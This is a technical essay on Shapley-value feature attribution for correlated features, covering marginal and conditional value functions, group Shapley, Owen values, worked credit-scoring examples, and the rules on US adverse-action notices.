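# Shapley attributions for groups of dependent features: group players, Owen values, partition trees and cohort Shapley

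## Why correlated features make Shapley attributions disagree

Feature attribution divides one prediction of a model among its inputs, or features. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return a probability of default. An attribution then assigns a number of percentage points of that probability to each feature. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that declines an application to send the applicant a notice, so the lender must work out which attributes in the model contributed to the refusal (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021, *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*). Hospitals face the same problem when an algorithm recommends intensive care for a patient and a doctor wants to know why.

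The dominant attribution method uses a rule from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally, and the SHAP method of Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2017) popularised it in machine learning, where the features are the team members and the prediction is the winnings. The two standard versions of the method give the same answer when features are independent but can disagree sharply when they are correlated, because the calculation needs a prediction for cases in which some features are missing, and there is more than one reasonable way to fill in the missing values. Several later methods address this by crediting whole groups of features, by passing credit down a tree of groups, or by averaging only over real cases that resemble the one being explained.

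### The Shapley value

Write $f$ for the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the case to explain and $N$ for the set of its $d$ features. The method needs a value function $v$: a rule that gives the prediction to expect from the features in a subset $S$ alone. With no features, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction. With all of them, $v(N)$ is $f(x)$. The credit of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

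The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) interpret the formula in terms of a coalition that forms one feature at a time. A feature's credit is the change in $v$ when it joins, averaged over all orderings.

Suppose the average applicant has a 10 percent chance of default and one applicant has a 30 percent chance. Income alone would raise the expected prediction from 10 to 18 percent, and debt alone would raise it to 16. If income enters first, it gets credit for 8 points and debt gets the remaining 12. If debt enters first, it gets 6 and income gets 14. Averaging over the two orders gives income 11 points and debt 9, which add up to the 20-point difference between this applicant and the average.

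The rule is attractive because it is the only one with all four of these properties. Efficiency means that the credits add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every subset receive the same credit. The null player property means that a feature that adds nothing to any subset receives zero credit. Additivity means that a player's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of its credits in each game.

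This uniqueness holds only for a given value function $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, observed that the four properties constrain $v$ and not the model $f$, so building $v$ from $f$ in a different way can produce different credits.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Two constructions of $v$ dominate the literature. The marginal value function, also called interventional, keeps the known features at their actual values and fills in the absent ones from their own distribution, ignoring the known ones:

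$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{-S})\bigr].$$

The conditional value function, also called observational, averages the prediction over cases that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Here $X$ is a case drawn at random, and $X_{-S}$ is the part of it outside $S$. For an applicant with a very low income and an unknown loan amount, the marginal calculation uses the loan amounts of all applicants, including millionaires, while the conditional calculation uses only the amounts requested by people with that income. The two calculations agree when the features are independent.

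Critics of the marginal version object that it mixes values from different people. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, list some results: patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure, people who graduated from high school before they were born, and people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. These are off-distribution points, combinations of values that the data do not contain and that may be impossible. A model has learned nothing about them, so its output there may be arbitrary, and Mase and his co-authors conclude that users cannot trust an explanation that depends on it. Such points are hard to avoid when a model uses engineered features. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that if one feature is the product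 of two others, almost any substitute value for it breaks the arithmetic. They also describe an attack by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on synthetic ones, so that the marginal explanation does not reveal the discrimination.

The marginal version still has a principled defence. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To find out what one input does, an experimenter sets it by hand and lets the others vary as they usually do. The average output is exactly $v_{\text{marg}}$. Whatever makes income and loan amount move together in the world doesn't affect this experiment, because the experimenter changes the income value given to the model, not anyone's actual income.

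Their objection to the conditional version is that it can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the two features are exact copies, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average prediction is ½. In a case where both features are 1, learning that $x_2 = 1$ also tells us that $x_1 = 1$, which raises the expected prediction to 1. Feature 2 therefore gets ½ when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, for an average credit of ¼. The marginal version gives it zero. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a linear model fitted to predict diabetes progression, where the conditional method gave credit to all seven of the ten features that the model ignored.

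The conditional version is also hard to compute. It requires the distribution of the absent features given every possible subset of known ones, which means $2^d$ distributions for $d$ features, and in practice these are unknown. Averaging over exact matches in the data does not solve this. If no other person shares any of the applicant's exact values, then whichever feature enters first uniquely identifies the applicant and receives all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same share regardless of the model. Analysts therefore have to estimate the distributions with a further model, whose errors carry over into the attributions. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22.

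### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) made the best-known attempt to reconcile the two positions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They argued that the right value function depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommended the marginal one, which is true to the model, for understanding how a particular model behaves, and the conditional one, which is true to the data, for using the model only to learn about a process in the world. They supported each recommendation with an experiment.

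For the model half, they fitted a logistic regression to loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and then set the features to their average values one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking than under the conditional one. This result is largely expected because, in a linear model with coefficients $\beta_j$ and feature means $\mu_j$, the marginal credit of feature $j$ is $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which is the amount by which the output falls when that feature is moved to its mean. The test therefore favours the marginal ranking, as they more or less acknowledge. It still shows that an applicant who acted on the conditional ranking would waste effort on features that the model barely uses.

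For the data half, they took gene expression measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated cluster and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal credit, because the conditional method gives some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, the marginal ranking also recovered more of the 40 than it had with the lasso. An analyst can therefore share credit among correlated features either in the attribution or in the training of the model. In this experiment, fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional quantities took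 six hours.

Most authors now repeat this compromise, but the argument continues. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops confidence intervals for the conditional version but still writes that the choice between the conditional and marginal versions "is not a settled matter". He argues that the two estimate different quantities and that neither is always better. He adds that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used implementation for tree-based models, default to the marginal version, so many users have made the choice without noticing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that the value function is often the most consequential one.

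A user study did not settle which Shapley variant is best. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight variants to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No variant reliably improved decision accuracy. Conditional attributions did raise participants' confidence, with the odds of a higher confidence rating about 1.6 times those with no explanation. Higher confidence without reliably better accuracy is a reason to be wary of judging value functions by how convincing people find them.

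### Two models that agree and explanations that do not

An example from Miroshnikov and colleagues shows how the disagreement arises. Take three features with mean zero. The first two are near-copies, each equal to a common signal plus a little noise of its own, and the third is independent of both. One might think of $x_1$ as the income an applicant states and $x_2$ as the income the bank verifies, both on a standardised scale. Now consider a family of models,

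$$f_a(x) = (1+a)\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2 + x_3, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

The model weights the two incomes equally when $a = 0$, but at $a = 1$ the weight on stated income has doubled and the weight on verified income is zero. The two predictions differ by $x_1 - x_2$, which is always small for real applicants and is zero for an applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

The marginal credits are the coefficients times the values, $1+a$ and $1-a$. The conditional credits are both about 1 whatever $a$ is, because knowing either income is almost as good as knowing both. Whichever income enters first raises the expected prediction by about 2, the other adds almost nothing, and each comes first in half of the orders. If the standard deviation is 1 for the common signal and 0.1 for the noise, the exact conditional credits at $a = 1$ are about 1.01 and 0.99.

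| Model | Value function | Credit of $x_1$ | Credit of $x_2$ | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$ | marginal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $a = 0$ | conditional | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $a = 1$ | marginal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $a = 1$ | conditional | about 1 | about 1 | 2 |

A lender that retrains its model every few months could move from $a = 0$ to $a = 1$ by accident, since the two fit the data almost equally well. Under the marginal method, verified income would then disappear from the reasons in its refusal notices, although almost no applicant's score had changed. Under the conditional method, the notices would stay the same, but they would give verified income as a reason even though the model did not use it. Both objections are fair, and both concern the credit given to $x_2$ when $a = 1$.

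The last column shows that the pair's total is 2 for both models and both value functions. The attributions differ only in how they divide that 2 between two features that carry nearly the same information, so they would agree if the lender reported one figure for "income". The example is a favorable case because the third feature is independent of the pair and enters the model additively.

### Dilution

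Near-copies cause another problem even when everyone agrees on the value function. Suppose ten near-copies of the same signal replace the pair of incomes, and their joint contribution is still 2. Under the conditional method, the first copy to enter gets nearly all the credit. Each copy comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets about 0.2 on average. An unrelated feature with a credit of 0.5 now outranks every copy, although the shared signal is four times as important. The marginal method gives the same ranking if training happens to spread the coefficients evenly over the copies. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe this as a practical problem for models with many dependent features, because informative features fall to the bottom of the ranked list while less useful independent ones rise.

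Some people don't regard the sharing as a fault. *Feature Importance* (2023) compares Shapley values with LOCO (leave one covariate out), which measures how much accuracy a model loses when an analyst drops one feature. If two features are exact copies, dropping either one doesn't reduce accuracy, so LOCO gives both a score of zero. Defenders of the Shapley value point out that it gives both the same positive score, which seems better. But the same paper has an example in which correlation makes a feature the model depends on look unimportant under both measures. A biologist choosing genes for further tests may be happy to see credit spread over a correlated cluster. Sharing is worse for an applicant who receives only the top few reasons for a refusal, because credit for the strongest reason may be split among ten features that each score too low to make the list.

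Adding the split credits back together works in the income example, but Kumar and colleagues show that it can fail. They start with two features, A and B, and add an exact copy of B called C, using the conditional value function throughout. Without C, A enters after B in half of the orders. With C, A enters after B or C, or both, in two thirds of them. If A's contribution depends on whether B's information is already present, A's credit changes, even though C adds no new information and the predictions on real cases stay the same. Since the credits must still add up to the same total, the combined credit of B and C then differs from what B had on its own.

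## Treating a group of features as one player

Adding up the credits of correlated features is unreliable because each feature has still entered the calculation on its own. The alternative is to group the features before the calculation starts. An analyst chooses a grouping, which puts each feature in exactly one group, and then lets each group enter or stay out as a whole. Game theorists call the result the quotient game, though "group game" is a plainer name. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, worked out this method for explaining model predictions.

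### The group game

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a grouping with $m$ groups. The credit of group $G_i$ is

$$\phi_{G_i} = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup G_i) - v(T)\bigr].$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of groups, not features, and $v(T)$ is the ordinary value function applied to all the features in those groups. The rest of the Shapley formula is unchanged, so the groups' credits still satisfy its four properties.

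Grouping greatly reduces computation. With 50 features, the ordinary formula has $2^{49}$ terms for each feature, which is more than 500 trillion. If those features are put into 5 groups, it has 16 terms for each group. An analyst using the conditional value function also has far fewer distributions to estimate, because the group game involves only the $2^5 = 32$ subsets made of whole groups.

Grouping also narrows the dispute over how to fill in absent features. Suppose a lender puts stated income and verified income in one group. The marginal calculation then never creates an off-distribution point by pairing one applicant's stated income with another's verified income. It can still create such points by mixing values from different groups, such as one applicant's income and another's loan amount.

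If the groups are independent of one another, the dispute disappears from the group game altogether. Knowing the features in $T$ then gives no information about the rest, so averaging over cases that share the known values is the same as averaging over everyone:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{-T})\bigr].$$

Features within a group can depend on each other to any degree, because the group game always includes or excludes them together. In real data, though, the groups are seldom fully independent of each other.

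### Adding up the credits afterwards

The obvious alternative is a summed attribution, which adds up the Shapley values of the individual features in each group. Aas and colleagues used this method in 2019 to address the dilution problem in a model of mortgage default. The model had 28 features derived from a year of customers' account balances and transactions. They sorted these into 12 clusters by rank correlation and reported one total per cluster.

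The marginal and conditional methods still disagreed after the attributions were summed within clusters. For one of the two customers Aas and her co-authors show, their conditional estimates had the twelfth cluster raising the predicted probability of default more than any other cluster. Under Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's original approximation, which fills in absent features marginally, the same cluster lowered it more than any other. Aas and her co-authors trust the conditional figures because their method came closer to the true values in simulations, but they had defined those true values conditionally. The example shows how much group totals can differ between methods, but not which total to use.

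Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the summed attribution, because it takes longer to compute, since it needs all the individual credits first, and in general does not give the Shapley values of the group game. The first objection is sound. The second is weaker, because the Shapley value is unique only once the players are chosen. An analyst who treats single features as the players can reply that the summed attribution adds up the correct credits and that the group game changes the players.

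### The product example

A small example shows how far the two totals can differ. A model multiplies features 2 and 3 and ignores feature 1, which is an exact copy of feature 2, perhaps the same measurement stored in two columns:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_2 x_3, \qquad x_1 = x_2.$$

All three features have mean zero, and feature 3 is independent of the other two. The case to explain has $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 1$, so the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.

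Under the conditional value function, knowing feature 3 alone gives an expected prediction of 0, because feature 2 averages zero. Knowing feature 1, feature 2 or both, without feature 3, also gives 0. Once feature 3 and at least one of the copies are known, the expected prediction is 1, so all the credit goes to whichever feature completes such a combination. In four of the six orders of entry, a copy comes before feature 3, and feature 3 gets the credit. Feature 1 gets it only in the order 3, 1, 2, and feature 2 only in the order 3, 2, 1. The Shapley values of features 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the two copies together get 1/3.

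If the two copies enter as one player, there are only two orders. The group gets the credit in one and feature 3 gets it in the other, so each gets 1/2.

The marginal calculation sets feature 2 without regard to feature 1, so knowing feature 1 changes nothing. Feature 1 gets 0, and features 2 and 3 share the credit equally.

| Value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Summed credit of {1, 2} | Credit of {1, 2} as one player |
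|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conditional | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| marginal | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only the conditional sum differs from 1/2, which is a numerical example of the problem Kumar and colleagues identified. More copies make it worse. With $k$ copies of the same measurement, feature 3 gets no credit only when it enters before all of them, which happens in one order out of $k+1$. The copies' summed credit is then $1/(k+1)$, or about 0.09 for ten copies, while as one player they still get 1/2. It seems hard to defend a group total that shrinks just because the data contain duplicate columns.

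A drawback of the group game is that a group's credit can depend on how the analyst has grouped the other features. Feature 3, for example, has a conditional credit of 2/3 when the copies are separate players and 1/2 when they form one player. A summed credit doesn't have this dependence, because the individual credits are the same for every grouping.

### When the two totals agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that the group game and the summed attribution give identical totals under two conditions. One is that the model is additive across groups, which means that it is a sum of functions that each use the features of a single group:

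$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x_{G_i}).$$

The other is that the groups are independent of one another. Under both conditions, the credit of group $G_i$ by either route is simply

$$f_i(x_{G_i}) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i(X_{G_i})\bigr].$$

The proof splits the conditional value function into a sum with one term per group. The split follows from additivity, and independence makes each term depend only on the known features of its own group. A group that enters as one player therefore changes the total by the same amount whichever groups have already entered, and that amount is its credit. When features enter one at a time, each feature's contribution depends only on which members of its own group have already entered. The members' credits are therefore the Shapley values of a game played within the group, and by efficiency they add up to the group's credit.

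Both conditions are needed. In the product example, the groups are independent but the model multiplies across them, and the conditional sum is too low. The sum can also be wrong when the model is additive but the groups are dependent. Suppose a model adds features A and B, and that A, B and an unused feature C are exact copies with mean zero and value 1. The prediction is 2, and whichever feature enters first gets all of it, so each feature averages 2/3. The summed credit of B and C is 4/3, but as one player against A they get 1. The totals differ because A carries the same information as the group.

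With the marginal value function, which Jullum and colleagues do not use, the proof requires only additivity across groups. Independence was needed only to stop known features in one group from changing expectations about another, and the marginal calculation does not use that information. In the example with A, B and C, the marginal credits are 1, 1 and 0, and B and C together get 1 whether their credits are added or they are treated as one player.

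Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a model contains the product of two independent features from different groups. Whichever of the two enters later gets the credit for their interaction. In a random order of all the features, each comes after the other half the time, and so do their groups in a random order of the groups, so the interaction is split equally either way. The split is different in the product example because its group contains two features, either of which can supply the missing information.

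### What the simulations found

Because the conditions rarely hold in practice, Jullum and colleagues ran simulations to measure how much the two totals differ without them. They drew ten Gaussian features, each with variance 1, and gave every pair the same correlation, which they set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They used two groupings, one with groups of four, four and two features and one with five groups of two. For each of 100 test cases, they took the absolute difference between the two totals for each group and averaged it over the groups, calling the result the mean absolute deviation.

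They applied this to three linear models and three additive models built from cosines. In each family, the first model had no interactions, the second had interactions only within groups, and the third had interactions between groups. They used the true Gaussian distribution for the conditional calculations, so errors from fitting a distribution do not affect the results.

In the linear family, correlation raised the deviation, and products of features from different groups did not raise it without correlation. Another experiment fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between them. With groups of four, four and two, any increase in the correlation between groups raised the deviation, while with five groups of two, only a strong correlation did. The first two additive models behaved much like their linear counterparts.

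In all the linear experiments, the deviation was larger with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest that more features per group may add variance to the summed attribution. Unequal group sizes could also explain the difference. If the correlation were 1, all ten features would carry the same information and each would get a tenth of the credit. The summed attribution would then give 40, 40 and 20 percent to the groups of four, four and two, whereas the group game would give each a third. With five pairs, both methods would give each pair 20 percent, so the deviation would be zero. Part of this effect should remain at a correlation of 0.9.

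The odd result is the third additive model. Jullum and colleagues report a large deviation for it even when all ten features are independent, and no further rise as the correlation grows. In theory the deviation at zero correlation should be exactly zero. The model's seven interactions all join two features from different groups, under both groupings, and have the form

$$h(a,b) = ab + ab^2 + ba^2.$$

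If only $a$ is known, the expected value of $h$ is $a$, because $b$ has mean 0 and variance 1. If only $b$ is known, it is $b$. The interaction therefore gives $a$ a credit of

$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[h(a,b) - a - b\bigr],$$

and this is the same number whether $a$ enters alone or with its group. The cosines involve one feature each and cannot cause a difference.

Simulation error is one possible source of the gap. Jullum and colleagues estimated each conditional expectation by Monte Carlo integration, averaging 1,000 random draws, and they note that this keeps the deviation from being exactly zero when the theorem applies. They scaled every model so that its predictions have a standard deviation of 1, so a typical average of 1,000 draws is off by at most $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. The Shapley formula combines several such averages. If the draws for different subsets are independent,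 the weights in the formula imply that simulation error adds an average deviation of no more than about 0.03. The same limit applies to the linear model with products between groups, which showed no comparable gap at zero correlation.

Monte Carlo error can therefore explain a small deviation in every model, but it is a poor explanation for one model standing out. The scaling may not have taken effect for this model. Its unscaled predictions have a standard deviation of about 8.8, so the error would be almost nine times as large. A coding mistake, or a simulated function that differs from the printed one, could also explain the deviation. Until someone reruns the experiment, its result for this model is weak evidence that interactions between independent features make the two totals differ. The product example is better evidence that interactions matter, but it requires redundant features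 inside a group.

### Three groups for a car insurer

Jullum and colleagues also tried the method on a public car insurance data set with 10,302 records and 23 features. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether a customer would make a claim. The model ranked a random customer with a claim above a random one without a claim about 82 percent of the time, and its average predicted probability of a claim was 27.3 percent. They then grouped the features by meaning into personal information, track record and car information, and explained the predictions for four people.

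For a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work and has two children who drive, personal information was the feature group that raised the prediction most. For a 37-year-old father with a revoked licence and ten points on his driving record, it was track record. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the prediction, while track record raised it and the car raised it by a smaller amount. All three groups lowered the prediction for a 50-year-old woman with a PhD, a minivan and no previous claims.

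These explanations are easier to read with three bars than with 23. But the exercise is only an illustration. It has no known correct answer, and Jullum and colleagues did not compare the group credits with the summed credits of individual features or ask customers whether the explanations were useful.

A group's credit also doesn't show how much each feature in the group contributed. Jullum and colleagues attribute the first woman's result to her commute and her two young drivers. This is plausible, but the group credit isn't enough to confirm it, because income, education, gender and marital status are in the same group and any of them may have contributed. The fourth customer has an even longer commute of 42 miles, yet her personal information lowers the prediction. Perhaps the commute still counted against her and something else in the group outweighed it, but we can't tell from one number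 for the whole group.

### What a refusal notice needs

For a lender in the United States, such omissions are a legal problem. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the statement of reasons for a refusal must be specific and indicate the principal reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was such a factor, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. According to the commentary, there is no fixed number of reasons, but giving more than four is unlikely to help.

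Suppose a lender groups missed payments with the length of the applicant's credit history. The missed payments add 6 percentage points to the predicted probability of default and a long history subtracts 5, so the two mostly cancel and the group's credit is 1 point. If income adds 3 points, a notice based on group credits would list income first and might omit credit history, even though the missed payments raised the predicted probability the most.

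A group name can also be too vague even when the group's attribution is large. Similarly, under the commentary in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references", and a lender that considers bank references and other references as distinct factors should treat them separately. One sample letter in the appendix does use broad headings such as income, employment and credit history, but under each heading the lender ticks a more specific reason, such as being unable to verify the applicant's income.

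The regulation does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. One acceptable method picks the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In a scorecard that adds up points, that shortfall is the factor's marginal Shapley credit with the sign reversed. Another acceptable method uses the average for applicants who only just passed instead, which gives a marginal credit against a different reference population. Neither method involves groups, but the commentary also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results.

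This duty still stands, although the CFPB has changed much of what surrounds it. In May 2025 it withdrew its guidance on refusal notices based on complex algorithms, as listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew a 2023 circular in which it told lenders that use AI not to rely on the sample checklist of reasons when those reasons were not specific and accurate, as listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The commentary on the sample forms still contains much the same warning that ticking the closest reason on the list does not satisfy the requirement if the lender actually used a different factor.

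The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself with a final rule in April 2026, which took effect on July 21. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the rule deals with disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The summary of the changes in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no change to the notice requirement. A separate rule in May 2026 removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans, but it does not concern notices to applicants. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued in October over the narrowing or removal of three protections in the regulation.

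A lender can still use the group game to find out which kinds of information mattered most. Grouping also keeps ten versions of the same measurement from all dropping off the list. To write the notice, the lender must then divide each leading group's credit among its members, using a method such as the Owen value. It must do the same for groups with small totals, because large credits of opposite sign may have cancelled out within them.

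## Owen values: dividing a group's credit among its members

The game theorist Guillermo Owen (not the Owen of Mase, Owen and Seiler) proposed a rule for dividing a group's credit among its members in 1977. He was studying games with "a priori unions", in which some players agree beforehand to act together, as parties in a governing coalition do. In feature attribution, the unions are the groups of features, and each feature's credit depends on the grouping.

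For feature $j$ in group $G_i$, the Owen value is

$$\mathrm{Ow}_j = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{G_i\}} \; \sum_{K \subseteq G_i \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{|K|!\,(|G_i|-|K|-1)!}{|G_i|!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup K \cup \{j\}) - v(T \cup K)\bigr].$$

Here $T$ is a set of other groups, each present in full, and $K$ is a set of features from $j$'s own group. The two fractions are ordinary Shapley weights, one for the groups and one for the members of $G_i$. If every group has only one feature, or if one group contains all the features, one fraction is always 1 and the formula reduces to the Shapley value.

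### Orderings that keep each group together

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all orderings of the features. The Owen value averages it only over the orderings in which each group's members appear consecutively. The order of the groups is random, and so is the order of the members within each group.

In the product example, the model multiplies features 2 and 3, and feature 1 is an unused copy of feature 2. With the groups {1, 2} and {3}, four of the six orderings remain. In each, one feature raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit.

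| Order of entry | Feature credited, conditional | Feature credited, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |

The Owen values of features 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 under the conditional value function, and 0, 1/2 and 1/2 under the marginal one.

The two missing orderings are 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1, in which feature 3 enters between the copies. Under the conditional value function, feature 3 gets the credit in both, which raises its ordinary Shapley value to 2/3. Under the marginal value function, feature 2 gets the credit in one and feature 3 in the other, so leaving out these orderings doesn't change the attributions.

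Economists know the conditional version as a glove market. Players 1 and 2 each own a left glove, player 3 owns a right glove, and only a pair is worth anything. The lecture slides *Applied cooperative game theory* (Wiese, 2010) list the same four orderings for three players with this grouping and also give player 1 a value of 1/4. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to such rules for people who explain AI systems, uses the same game to show when the value arises. Averaged over all orderings, two thirds of it arises when the second player to enter joins and one third when the last one does. With the grouping, half arises at each of these steps.

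The two value functions give the same group totals, because the groups are independent, but different values for the members. The same is true of the lender's two income features. The lender's model adds up contributions from independent groups, so its Owen values equal the ordinary Shapley values. The lender therefore still has to choose between the value functions if it names one of the two incomes in a refusal notice.

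Owen values also dilute credit within a group, though less than ordinary Shapley values do. With $k$ copies of the measurement in the product example, the group keeps its conditional credit of 1/2 however large $k$ is, and each copy gets $1/(2k)$. For ten copies that is 0.05 each, compared with about 0.009 under the ordinary Shapley value. Sorting all the features by Owen value will still put the copies near the bottom of the list, so it is better to rank the groups first and then examine the features within each group.

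### Groups first, then members

A two-step procedure gives the same numbers. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe it as two rounds of bargaining, first among the unions and then among the members of each union over what it obtained. The Shapley value determines the division in both rounds.

The second round needs a value for every subset of the group. The Owen value uses the amount that the subset would have earned in the first round if it had gone there in place of the whole group. For a subset $K$ of $G_i$ this is

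$$w(K) = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup K) - v(T)\bigr].$$

In the product example, suppose feature 1 alone represents the pair in the game with feature 3. Under the conditional value function, it gets 1/2, the same as the pair would, because it carries the same information. Feature 2 alone also gets 1/2, so the Owen value divides the pair's 1/2 equally between them, giving each 1/4. Under the marginal value function, feature 1 alone gets 0 and feature 2 alone gets 1/2, so feature 2 gets the pair's full 1/2.

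This version also shows why the members' shares add up. When $K$ is the whole group, $w(K)$ is the group's credit in the group game. The second round uses the Shapley value to divide $w$, and the Shapley value is efficient, so the shares sum to that credit. Game theorists call this the quotient game property, and He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, credit Eyal Winter with verifying it for the Owen value in 1992. The ordinary Shapley value lacks the property because many of its orderings split a group. For example, the ordering 1, 3, 2 corresponds to no ordering of the two groups, and such orderings lower the copies' summed credit to 1/3.

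An analyst can therefore show a chart with one bar per group and let the reader expand any bar into smaller bars that add up to it. In the earlier refusal-notice example, missed payments and a long credit history nearly cancelled within one group. If the model simply adds such contributions, their bars would be 6 and −5 percentage points, and missed payments would rank ahead of income, which has 3 points.

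### Which axioms single it out

Owen characterised his value by five axioms, which *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom* (Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya, 2005) restates. Efficiency, additivity and the null player property carry over from the Shapley value, and the other two axioms replace its symmetry axiom. Symmetry within groups requires equal credit for two members of the same group that add the same amount to every subset. Symmetry between groups requires equal totals for two groups that add the same amount to every set of other groups.

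It isn't hard to see why these five leave only one possible rule. One can write any game as a weighted sum of simple games, each of which pays 1 if all the features in some set $S$ are present and 0 otherwise. Additivity means that we can solve the simple games separately. Features outside $S$ are null players and get nothing. The groups that have members in $S$ are interchangeable, so they divide the 1 equally, and the members of $S$ inside each group then divide that group's part equally. If $\lambda_S$ is the weight of the simple game for $S$, and $m_S$ is the number of groups with members in $S$, the result is

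$$\mathrm{Ow}_j = \sum_{S \ni j} \frac{\lambda_S}{m_S\,|G_i \cap S|}.$$

The conditional game in the product example has weight 1 on {1, 3}, weight 1 on {2, 3} and weight −1 on {1, 2, 3}, where the negative weight corrects for double counting. The Owen value gives feature 1 half of the first weight and a quarter of the last, or 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The ordinary Shapley value divides each weight equally among all the features in its set, so feature 1 gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

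Symmetry between groups is the axiom that distinguishes the Owen value from the ordinary Shapley value. The Shapley value satisfies the other four axioms, since it treats equal features equally whether or not they share a group. It fails symmetry between groups in the product example, where {1, 2} and {3} have identical roles in the group game but their members' conditional credits sum to 1/3 and 2/3, respectively.

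In exchange, the Owen value loses symmetry between features in different groups. Naudot and colleagues prove this with a game in which any two of three players are enough to win. The ordinary Shapley value gives each player 1/3. If players 1 and 2 form a group, player 3 joins either first, when one player is not enough to win, or last, when the other two have already won. Player 3 therefore gets 0, and the others get 1/2 each. A feature can lose all its credit because an analyst grouped two others, even when all three are interchangeable in the value function.

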